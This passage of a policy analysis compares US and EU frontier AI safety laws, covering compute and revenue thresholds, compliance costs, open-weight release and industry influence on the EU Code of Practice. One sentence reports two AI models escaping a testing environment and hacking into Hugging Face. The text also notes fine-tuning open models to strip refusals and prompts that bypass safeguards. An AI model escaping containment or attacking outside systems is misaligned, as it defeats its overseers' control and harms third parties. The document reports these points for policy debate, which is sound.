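A requirement for government approval can cost a leader more than its rivals. Sacks warned that an AI regulator would create long queues of models waiting for tests. Suppose a new model would earn the leader an extra $5 million a day. A 30-day wait would then cost it $150 million in postponed or lost revenue, more than seven times the compliance cost in the worked example, and give its rivals a month to catch up. The risk of government action against a leader's newest product is real, since the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. But a startup with one product and little cash might not survive a delay that a large company could absorb.

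Certification can help established developers or their smaller rivals. In Tsoy's model, businesses pay more for a safer language model because accidents cost them money. An official certificate could help an unknown developer win customers who would otherwise stay with a well-known one, which may gain little from being certified itself. But if large customers start to insist on certificates, small developers will have to pay for them even though they are exempt.

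A leading developer may also favour regulation because of how it affects the developer's customers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer of a general-purpose system and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for medical use. If a regulator sets suitable minimum standards for both, each can count on the other to do its part, and both can earn more than they would without regulation. A weak standard for the specialist alone can make the product less safe, because the developer spends less on safety and leaves the specialist to make up the difference. In many cases the developer profits from this. Tsoy finds no backfiring in a model that includes competition among specialists, so the result may depend on how the market works. It is still a reason to examine a leading developer's call to "regulate uses, not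 models" as closely as its support for a frontier safety law.

Thresholds also change how firms behave. In the worked example, a developer with revenue of $499 million would have to start paying $20 million a year as soon as it reached $500 million. If it keeps 20 cents of profit from each additional dollar of sales, it needs another $100 million in sales to recover that cost. Unless it expects to grow well past $600 million, it may do better to stay below the threshold, which would leave the leader with one fewer serious challenger. Legislators could phase the duties in as revenue grows, but that would make the rule more complicated and harder to enforce.

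## Compute and revenue thresholds and who pays for compliance

Legislators use training compute and the developer's revenue or spending to decide which companies must comply, because nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone has tested it. European and American lawmakers chose different thresholds and combined them differently, so the same company can have many obligations under one law and none under another.

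| Law | Models it covers | Developers that owe the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^23 operations: the Commission's indicative sign of a general-purpose model. Over 10^25: presumed systemic risk | Any provider of a systemic-risk model, whatever its revenue |
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| RAISE, as amended (New York) | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year |
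| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Over 10^26 operations | Large: revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk. Its provider has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. A lower threshold of 10^23, from guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, applies to models that generate text, speech, images or video. Providers of models between the two thresholds mainly have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data.

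California's SB 53 sets two thresholds. A company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", which must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only a "large" frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million, must also write and follow a safety framework, and only large developers face the penalty of up to $1 million. This is consistent with Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, which described SB 53 as a requirement for "the largest AI companies".

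New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. That test would have included a startup with rich investors and no customers. The amended act uses revenue instead, which exempts the same startup from the framework requirement. Illinois has since passed a frontier law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

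The federal bill has three tiers, and its dollar figures cover three years instead of one. A developer has to meet both a revenue test and a spending test to count as large. Revenue of $50 million over 36 months is only about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's figure, so it is mainly the spending test that keeps small companies out. The bill is harder on the smallest firms than California is in one respect, because any frontier developer that breaks its reporting rules, large or not, risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

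All three American texts add affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, so that a high-revenue parent can't avoid the threshold by using a small subsidiary. But the federal bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled, "through an intermediary", which literally excludes a parent that owns its laboratory directly. This is probably a drafting error, but a laboratory near the threshold would have good reason to rely on the literal wording.

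### Four developers under the four laws

Suppose four companies all offer their models in Europe and the United States. The first is a leading closed laboratory that earns $20 billion a year and has spent more than $10 billion on AI over three years. It trained one model with more than 10^26 operations and another with 6 × 10^25. The second is a startup that has spent $2 billion of its investors' money and earned $20 million over three years, and has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The third is an open-weight developer that earns $300 million a year, has spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years and trained its best model with 5 × 10^25 operations. The fourth adapts another developer's open-weight model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, using a further 10^23.

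| Developer | EU AI Act | California and New York | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading closed laboratory | Systemic-risk duties for both models | Framework and reports for the larger model only | Everything, including outside verification, for the larger model only |
| Startup with little revenue | Systemic-risk duties | Release report and incident reports | Release report and incident reports |
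| Mid-sized open-weight developer | Systemic-risk duties | Nothing | Nothing |
| Firm that fine-tunes another's model | Normally no duties as a model provider | Probably nothing | Unclear |

The rules treat the open-weight developer most unevenly. Europe requires nearly as much of it as of the leader, because the exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk, while the American laws do not apply to it. If its next model passes 10^26 operations, it will still fall below California's revenue threshold but will count as large under the federal bill. It would then have 90 days, or until a year after enactment if that is later, to publish a framework, register its main owners with the government and hire an independent auditor. It would also have to send officials a quarterly summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The auditor would check every year whether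 the company had followed its framework.

Only the leading developer would have the most expensive federal duty, keeping a licensed verification organisation permanently engaged. The verifier would report at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to say what it was doing about each recommendation. This top tier makes the bill less useful for entrenching the largest firms, though their most likely challengers are in the middle tier.

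The startup already meets the federal bill's spending threshold for the next tier, so earning another $30 million would move it up. Under the state laws, it could earn $200 million a year for three years and still be exempt from the framework.

The fine-tuner's position depends on whose computation counts. The European Commission's guidelines make a company responsible as a provider when its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. Here a third would be 10^26, a thousand times what the fine-tuner used. California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", which also suggests that only the company's own share counts. The FRONTIER Act lacks those words and counts "the original training run" together with any later fine-tuning, so an aggressive official could say that the fine-tuner had trained a frontier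 model. That reading would make thousands of small businesses frontier developers, but Congress could rule it out by adding one clause.

### What compliance costs

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The estimate was for applications such as software that sorts job candidates. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later, during negotiations, so the estimate doesn't cover them.

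A study for the Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated that a company with no quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. A company that already had one would pay far less, so this fixed cost favors companies with a head start. But the estimates are for ordinary software firms, and a frontier developer also has to pay people to test whether its model can help design a virus.

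No comparable official figure exists for the American frontier laws. California's fiscal committees examine what a bill will cost the state, and the Congressional Budget Office normally estimates the cost of a federal bill only after a committee has approved it. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several language models to read the RAISE bill as a compliance officer would and estimate the work it required. Their estimates ranged from roughly 1,000 to 2,800 hours in the first year, or about one full-time employee, and were lower for later years. This is weak evidence because the models' figures were guesses and New York has since rewritten the bill. The estimates also cover only paperwork and leave out any testing or security work that a company would do only because of the law.

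Whether the rules entrench large developers depends on how much compliance actually costs. A developer at the bottom of the federal large tier spends about $333 million a year on AI. If compliance takes one employee who costs $400,000 a year, that is about 0.1 percent of AI spending, and no competitor will fail because of it. If it takes the $20 million a year assumed in the earlier example, that is 6 percent of AI spending and more than the company's revenue. For a developer at the bottom of the very large tier, the same $20 million is 0.6 percent of AI spending and a little over 1 percent of revenue.

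The cost of outside verification is even harder to estimate because the federal scheme has not licensed any verifiers yet. The U.S. House of Representatives' text would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand and what keeps new ones out. If only two or three organisations get a licence, they can charge what they like, but only the very largest developers will pay.

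The cost also depends on which duties Congress attaches to a threshold. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would add audits, limits on the pace of development and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with employee-like access. A company that can easily produce a ten-page report could be ruined if crossing the same threshold triggered all of these duties.

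### Capable models below 10^26

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, undermines every American threshold. It reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Developers train a model first on a large body of text and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the computation used in both stages and in fine-tuning, so a model can exceed the legal line even if its first stage does not. The EU also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Anthropic clarified that its figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*,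 a post on the forum LessWrong. Its models therefore fall below the line on the American measure.

Kaplan did not say which models. In a reply on the same forum, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Opus 5.5 and the largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above 10^26, and that several earlier Opus models are below it. If he is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under both state laws, since one model above the threshold is enough to qualify.

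Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the requirements for frameworks, reports on new releases and reports of critical safety incidents cover only a developer's frontier models. Anthropic could release a highly capable model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations without publishing any of the risk information that the laws require for a larger one. If that model escaped Anthropic's control, the company would have no duty under these provisions to report it. Some protections still apply to the company regardless of the model's size, such as California's for employees who report dangers.

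The compute threshold has already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, outside regulation, according to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

A developer that never trains a model with more than 10^26 operations isn't a frontier developer under California's law, New York's law or the federal bill, even if it earns billions and its models match the best. Europe's rules would cover it above 10^25. The American thresholds therefore favor developers that can build powerful models with less compute, and they give a developer whose training run would slightly exceed the threshold a reason to stop early.

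Officials would struggle to tell when a developer crosses a compute threshold, because laboratories generally keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic says outsiders have overestimated its figure. The federal bill would require large developers to register their names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not their training computation. The EU requires providers to document it.

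Some earlier projections now look doubtful for the same reason. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimated that xAI's Grok-3 became the first model above 10^26 operations in February 2025, and projected from trends that around 30 models would eventually pass that threshold. If outside estimates have been too high for other companies too, fewer models have passed it than projected, and the laws have covered less of the frontier than legislators supposed.

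### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

Two trends act on a compute threshold, and they pull in different directions. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more developers cross it. As algorithms improve, a given ability needs less computation, so more capable models slip under it. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, an ability that first appeared at 10^26 will be available at 10^25 after

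t = ln 10 / ln g

years. If efficiency triples every year, that takes about two years. If it improves sixfold, it takes 15 months. California's threshold was in force for less than a year before Kaplan's announcement.

A law can cope with this if someone has the power to adjust it. The EU's AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the Act's threshold as algorithms or hardware improve, and lets it move the threshold up or down. In California, a state department reviews the law's definitions every year and recommends changes, but the legislature has to enact them.

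The FRONTIER Act would let the responsible Commerce official raise the compute threshold and the revenue and spending figures, but not lower any of them. The official must choose the level that best captures models with catastrophic risk and must take "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account. Algorithmic efficiency is the main reason to lower the compute threshold, but the official would study that evidence every two years and decide only "whether an increase is warranted".

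A power only to raise thresholds makes sense for the dollar figures, since inflation and rising development costs would otherwise bring in firms that Congress meant to leave out. For the compute threshold, the same power means that regulators can reduce coverage of capable models, but only a new act of Congress can expand it.

States could not fill the gap either. The bill would stop them from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk, and it defines an AI developer as anyone who builds or owns a model. The ban therefore protects developers below 10^26 as well as those above. A company with a powerful model at 8 × 10^25 would owe no federal framework, and California couldn't demand one by lowering its own threshold. (The word "new" leaves some doubt about laws that already exist.)

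The bill reaches smaller models in one situation. If the Commerce Secretary suspended a frontier model as an imminent catastrophic risk, the order would normally extend to later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs, regardless of how much computation they used. This would close one loophole, but only after an emergency had begun.

The raise-only clause favours developers near the threshold and those with efficient methods, including Anthropic, though it is less clear who asked for it. Yet Anthropic has been arguing for a lower threshold. McCandlish said that the company called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and would have more of its models covered.

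### The dispute over 10^25

David Sacks has attacked the lower figure as a trap for startups. In a post of 17 October 2026, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said that a draft bill written by Anthropic "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He repeated the objection on 30 November on the grounds that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

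Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison. If most of 2026's Claude models used less than 10^26 operations in training, then many of the models Congress would want to cover fall below the proposed 10^26 threshold, though within a factor of ten of it.

Sacks has a stronger case about who can reach 10^25 operations. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A training run of 10^25 operations would then take about 7 million chip-hours and cost around $14 million, not counting staff, data or failed experiments. Plenty of startups can raise that much, and the cost will fall as chips get cheaper. If compliance really cost $20 million a year, these startups would spend more on it than on the training run.

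Adding a revenue or spending test to the bill would answer most of this objection. McCandlish described the 10^25 recommendation as one for large developers, and with such a test, a startup that had trained a 10^25 model for $14 million would remain exempt from the heavy duties. The compliance costs would fall on companies like Anthropic and on newly large rivals without its head start. The proposal is therefore poor evidence of a plan to burden startups, but the question about mid-sized competitors remains open.

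The bill's details may change. *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026) reported in October that Politico had obtained the confidential draft. Anthropic then promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Safety advocates had pressed for the revision because they thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

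### Small developers and severe risk

A revenue exemption protects new entrants, but low revenue doesn't make a developer's model safer. The startup in the second table trained a model with twice the computation of California's threshold, yet neither state requires a framework from it. A laboratory funded entirely by investors could remain exempt for years. Its model may even be more worrying than a large developer's if the laboratory has fewer people to test the model and guard the weights.

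Supporters of exemptions can reply that the most dangerous abilities tend to appear first at the companies that spend the most. Regulators can watch those few companies, learn which tests matter and later extend cheaper versions to everyone else. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a study of how California should implement SB 53, makes a related case for the law as a way to generate evidence before governments commit to stricter policies. It treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that will shape how the state manages risk for years.

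That defence depends on a regulator who can widen coverage as fast as smaller models gain the same abilities. The Commission could do this under existing law, but the Commerce official under the FRONTIER Act could not.

A law could cover small developers without imposing the full cost of compliance on them. It could require incident reports from every developer above a low compute threshold, since reporting costs almost nothing until something goes wrong. It could also require a short standard test for the most dangerous capabilities, perhaps run by the government, and impose the full framework only on developers whose models do badly on it, whatever their revenue. Such testing would match requirements to risk more closely than any of the four laws does, but it needs tests that officials trust and that a developer can't easily train a model to pass.

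California may soon extend its AI rules to more companies. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations for state baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow" and for independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the legislature adopted these without a size threshold, it would end the revenue exemption, and a startup would have to pay for outside testing before it had sold anything.

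## Safety rules written for closed models and their effect on open-weight release

A size threshold determines which developers a safety law covers, but an open-weight developer above the threshold may have no way to comply. Companies that run their best models on their own servers wrote the first safety frameworks, and several of the safeguards in those frameworks work only when the developer hosts the model.

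### What a developer can still do after release

Company A can monitor use because every request passes through its servers. It can scan for attempts to design a virus and keep logs for investigators. Company C can do the same for customers of its own paid service, and cloud companies can do it for the models they host, but nobody can monitor a copy that someone runs independently. How easy that is depends partly on the model's size. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that it is not easy to run locally. At half a byte per parameter, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or about 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most users will probably go through a host that could monitor them, but a well-funded criminal group could rent the chips and run the model itself.

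Blocking accounts works similarly. Company A can cut off a customer, though that person may return under a false name. Company C can cut off customers of its own service, but its only control over other users of the model is the licence. CEPA's *The AI Kill Switch* describes Responsible AI Licenses, which let people copy and modify a model but usually add about 13 restrictions on its use, such as bans on unlawful activity and disinformation. Hackers won't respect these terms, though a company with a legal department may.

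If a model turns out to be dangerous, the developer of a closed model can withdraw it within hours. The developer of an open-weight model can delete its own copy of the weights and ask sharing platforms to delete theirs, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep using them and pass them on. In practice, people stop using an open model when a better one comes out.

Patching is harder for Company C too. When someone finds a prompt that gets around Company A's safeguards, the company can update its filters for every user at once. Company C can publish a safer version, but an attacker can keep the old one or train the model a little further until it stops refusing. Safeguards last longest when the developer builds them in before release. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere removed dangerous biology from a model's training data. The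 model withstood 10,000 steps of training on such material, though it could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt.

Securing the weights is easier for Company C because it only has to prevent theft until it makes them free to download. That protection is still needed so that nobody gets the weights before the safety tests are finished. After release, the company can publish a digital fingerprint of the file so that users can check that nobody has tampered with their copy.

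Both companies can report incidents, but Company A will know about more of them. It can search its logs, whereas Company C has to rely on victims, researchers and the press. A legal duty to report what the developer knows is therefore easy for Company C to meet, and the government gets less information about incidents involving Company C's models.

Company C can comply with a law that requires it to monitor, block and patch only on its own service, but a law that requires it to control every copy of a model bans open release, even if the legislature didn't intend that.

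### California's vetoed shutdown duty

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it started to train a covered model. If this had meant shutting down every copy of the model, it would have ruled out publishing weights. The version that the legislature passed avoided this by defining a full shutdown as stopping the training, the model and any derivatives "controlled by a developer", so developers would not have had to be able to shut down copies that other people controlled.

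The bill's other duties extended further, to a model's derivatives, which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that anyone had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and those derivatives from causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. A company that fine-tuned the model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the responsible developer.

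Suppose someone spends $50,000 training Company C's model to stop refusing requests, then uses it to attack a power grid. Under SB 1047, a court could have asked whether Company C took reasonable care to prevent this before it published the weights. Company A would have owed the same care, but it decides who can fine-tune its model and can inspect the results. The same standard would therefore have been harder for Company C to meet. Company C would not have been automatically liable, because it could have argued that its precautions were reasonable or that the attacker had gained little from the model.

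Two members of Congress revived the shutdown idea in July 2026 when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". Its effect on open models depends on whether "them" means only the systems a developer runs or every copy. California's legislators had already found wording that resolves this ambiguity.

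### Open release under European and American law

The EU's AI Act gives open-source models a partial exemption. Their providers do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or supply information to companies that build on the models, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines deny the exemption to a provider that charges for the model, bans commercial use or requires its largest users to get a separate licence, which would exclude many models that anyone can download.

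The exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk. Company C then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, just as Company A does.

The Code of Practice adapts some of these duties to open release. Signatories can watch public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse, which doesn't require control over copies of the model. Their security duties for a model end when they publish its weights, and a model less capable than one already available for download is exempt from those duties. But a signatory's safeguards must withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how it plans to release the model. The Code's examples of suitable measures include keeping the weights private at first.

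Company C therefore has to show that the risk would be acceptable even after someone removed the safeguards. It could do this easily for a mediocre model, but perhaps not at all for one that could help a novice make a virus. The Code could in effect ban the open release of a model like that, although no article of the AI Act does so.

American law requires less of developers who release open weights. SB 53 and the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act both define deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing the weights. Developers who do so therefore have the usual reporting and framework duties, but neither measure requires them to monitor other people's copies or be able to switch them off. The security provisions in both apply only to unreleased or nonpublic weights.

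The FRONTIER Act lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification. If a company sold a model for a year and then published its weights, it would have to file a new report by the day of publication, provided that the change called for a fresh risk assessment. That seems reasonable, since a safety test of a filtered service reveals little about what people can do with the bare model. The bill also makes "loss of control" of a model a reportable incident but doesn't define the phrase, so it could be read to cover a company that gives up control of its weights on purpose. Officials probably won't treat every open release as an incident, but a sentence in the rules would settle the question.

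The bill's emergency power would have limited effect on an open model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. An order could take Company A's model out of use. It could also make Company C stop offering downloads and shut down its own service, but it would not remove copies others already hold.

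Other bills in Congress treat open-source models in opposite ways. One would prohibit the release of a covered model, "including open-source release", unless its developer complied with a federal testing program, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The developer would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Another, a 2026 transparency bill, exempts fully open-source models from its disclosure rules. Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* (2026) expects this exemption to intensify the debate over what "fully" means.

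### The White House exclusion and two ways to read it

In August 2026 the Trump administration finished a framework for voluntary government review of advanced models before release. It did not publish the document, so what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about a White House briefing for companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework also reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

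Accounts differ on whether the exclusion covers foreign models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) described an exemption for American open models, while the marketing company SmarterX relayed a Bloomberg report that Chinese ones also appeared exempt. The difference may have little practical effect. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said a voluntary scheme was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. The exclusion may not last. According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told companies at the briefing that they were considering whether to add open models.

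On one reading, the exclusion lightens the burden on open developers. A closed developer that takes part gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, during which the developer's own staff have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported the view that companies trying to catch up would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that the administration might want more American open models. A rule that delays OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not their open competitors seems unlikely to be meant to entrench the three largest laboratories.

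Nolan also reported the other reading, that customers may turn to closed models because they are "government-approved". Suppose a bank can choose between a closed model that the government has reviewed and a cheaper open model of the same quality. No law stops it from using the open one, but the employee who picks it will have to defend that choice if something goes wrong. The framework would then hurt open developers without imposing any duty on them. They may not be able to solve this by volunteering for review, since even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor, reported that most smaller and open-source companies were not at the preview. They therefore had little chance to ask.

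An open developer could both save a month and lose some banks as customers. It would lose them only if buyers knew which models the government had reviewed and cared about it. A secret review is a poor selling point because buyers can't tell what a model had to do to pass. Even a secret review would help sell a model if agencies or insurers began to ask for reviewed models, but letting open developers submit models voluntarily would remove most of their disadvantage.

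Excluding open models from vetting is harder to defend on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) notes that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones. That is a reason to exempt them for now, but it stops being a good one once open models reach the capabilities that worried the reviewers.

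### Dean Ball, David Sacks and official warnings

A government can discourage buyers from using open models without regulating the developers. Dean Ball described how in a 17 July 2026 post about Kimi K3, which onusoz (2026) reproduced in full. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Ball had been a White House AI policy adviser and was by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI. OpenAI competes with Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3.

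Ball guessed that the Trump administration would conclude that its "best strategy" was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. Every agency could issue informal guidance that spread doubt, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin that there "may be backdoors" (hidden flaws an outsider could exploit) in the models. "It needn't be that well justified", he wrote, because the aim was for every regulated company to back off. He advised against also frightening the large cloud companies, since startups would then turn to less reputable hosts.

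That weekend David Sacks replied that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Dellinger (2026), in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, reported the exchange and doubted both men's motives, noting that Sacks reportedly has nearly 500 stakes in companies with ties to AI.

Ball framed the idea as a forecast, writing "I would guess" and "I'd assume they will do some version of this". He dismissed talk of banning open source and said he might be comfortable with open models as risky as Kimi K3. Sacks claimed more than the post supports, since it contains no request from OpenAI and doesn't mention what other laboratories want. But Ball called the policy the government's best strategy and explained how to carry it out, which makes his forecast hard to tell apart from advice. He also argued in the same post that open-weight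 models discourage investment in AI, a complaint his employer has commercial reasons to share.

The method would raise rivals' costs through their customers. A bank that reads an official warning has to pay lawyers and security staff before it can use the model, and it may decide that the lower price isn't worth the trouble. The developer has no rule to comply with and often can't appeal. But if the model does have a backdoor, the warning protects the public. Outsiders can tell the two cases apart if the agency publishes its evidence, a step Ball thought unnecessary.

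An outright ban would be harder to apply than informal warnings, which let each buyer decide how much risk to take. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would affect an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or a startup that has improved one.

### Does open release add enough risk to justify heavier duties?

Stricter rules for open weights can be justified without appealing to closed developers' commercial interests. Open-weight developers mostly can't correct a mistake after release the way closed developers can, so it makes sense to ask them for more certainty beforehand. Kimi K3 gives this argument some support. Moonshot's technical post barely discussed risks or mitigations, according to thezvi, and early users reported finding no safeguards against misuse in biology.

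The usual reply is that regulators should look at marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a criminal can get the same help from a textbook, a search engine or an older model, publishing a new model changes little. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models this way before publishing their weights in August 2025. Its researchers acted as attackers and trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The trained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and added only slightly to what other open models could do in biology. OpenAI wanted to release the models, so it had an interest in finding little added risk, but the method was sound because it measured the model without its safeguards.

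Evidence from 2026 suggests that open models are getting closer to the frontier. By thezvi's reading of its figures, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that before Kimi K3 the best open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on narrow hacking tasks, down from six to ten months a year earlier. The institute found a larger gap on a longer test, in which a model has to complete a whole hacking operation. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the results. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed Claude model less than seven months older, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro fell short of another Claude model seven months older.

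In one private test of hacking ability, Kimi K3 performed about as well as GPT-5.5, but another tester found it worse than Grok 4.5 on most security tasks. It did unexpectedly well on a test of judgement in computational biology, where no earlier open model had come close to its score. That test measures skill at legitimate research, so the result doesn't prove that the model could help with a weapon. Anthropic's Fable refused most of the questions, which shows that a safeguard can withhold answers that an open model of similar ability might supply. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026).

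Marginal risk has a weakness as a test, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten models in a row each raise expected harm by 3 percent, every developer can say that its own release barely matters, yet expected harm rises by 34 percent overall. Ball similarly wrote that models like Kimi K3 make the world slightly more dangerous, but not enough for anyone to notice, and that at some point people will notice.

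The FRONTIER Act contains two slightly inconsistent versions of the test. One counts a model's help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the help is "not publicly available", so Company C could argue that an older open model already offers the same help. The other excludes information that the public can get from "a source other than a foundation model", which implies that older models don't count. If officials follow the second version, the baseline cannot rise from one release to the next. The EU Code's security rules, by contrast, compare a model with other downloadable models.

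Closed deployment has risks too. Mitchell reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, which counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days. No rule about publishing weights would have prevented that. Open models can also help defenders, who can run and adapt them without a supplier's permission.

The case for a heavier duty is therefore strongest for the first open model to develop a dangerous new ability. Its developer could test it with the safeguards removed and delay releasing the weights while others prepare their defences. The case is much weaker for a model that matches one anyone can already download. Applying the same rule to all open-weight models would burden both, and it would protect closed developers from competition even where the added risk was close to zero.

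Foreign releases complicate even the narrower duty. Moonshot did not submit Kimi K3 for the White House review, and thezvi expected it to ignore the Californian and European rules in practice. If American and European developers must wait while Moonshot publishes, the delay protects the public only until an equally capable Chinese model appears. Judging by the institute's figures for hacking, that might take only months, which is long enough to fix some software flaws but not to make a dangerous model safe to release.

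## Developers' influence on the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice went through three drafts before the final text, so outsiders can compare what developers asked for with what they got. This makes it one of the better cases for testing whether industry weakened an AI safety rule. The comparison is incomplete because the drafters and the companies also held meetings closed to everyone else.

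### Access to the drafting

In September 2024 the European Commission appointed thirteen outside experts, mostly academics, to write the Code. They led four working groups: one on transparency and copyright, one on identifying and assessing systemic risks, one on technical safeguards and one on companies' internal governance. The Commission's AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, organised the work. Drafts followed in November, December and March. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

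About 1,000 participants could give feedback, according to Euronews (2025). *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a similar German organisation, counts nearly 400 approved organisations. All of them could send written comments on the drafts, but the companies that build the models could also meet the chairs in separate workshops. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for these workshops. The list also included European developers such as Mistral.

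The other 350 or so organisations had no access to these workshops. Sources told the investigators that the AI Office had promised to circulate the minutes but did not. A writers' association or a civil rights group therefore had no way of knowing what developers had argued there, and couldn't rebut it.

In the general meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or type comments, but they could react to other people's remarks with emojis. People who wanted to speak sometimes had to apply for a slot before seeing the document under discussion. The AI Office held a workshop for civil society only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said officials told attendees that only minor changes were still possible.

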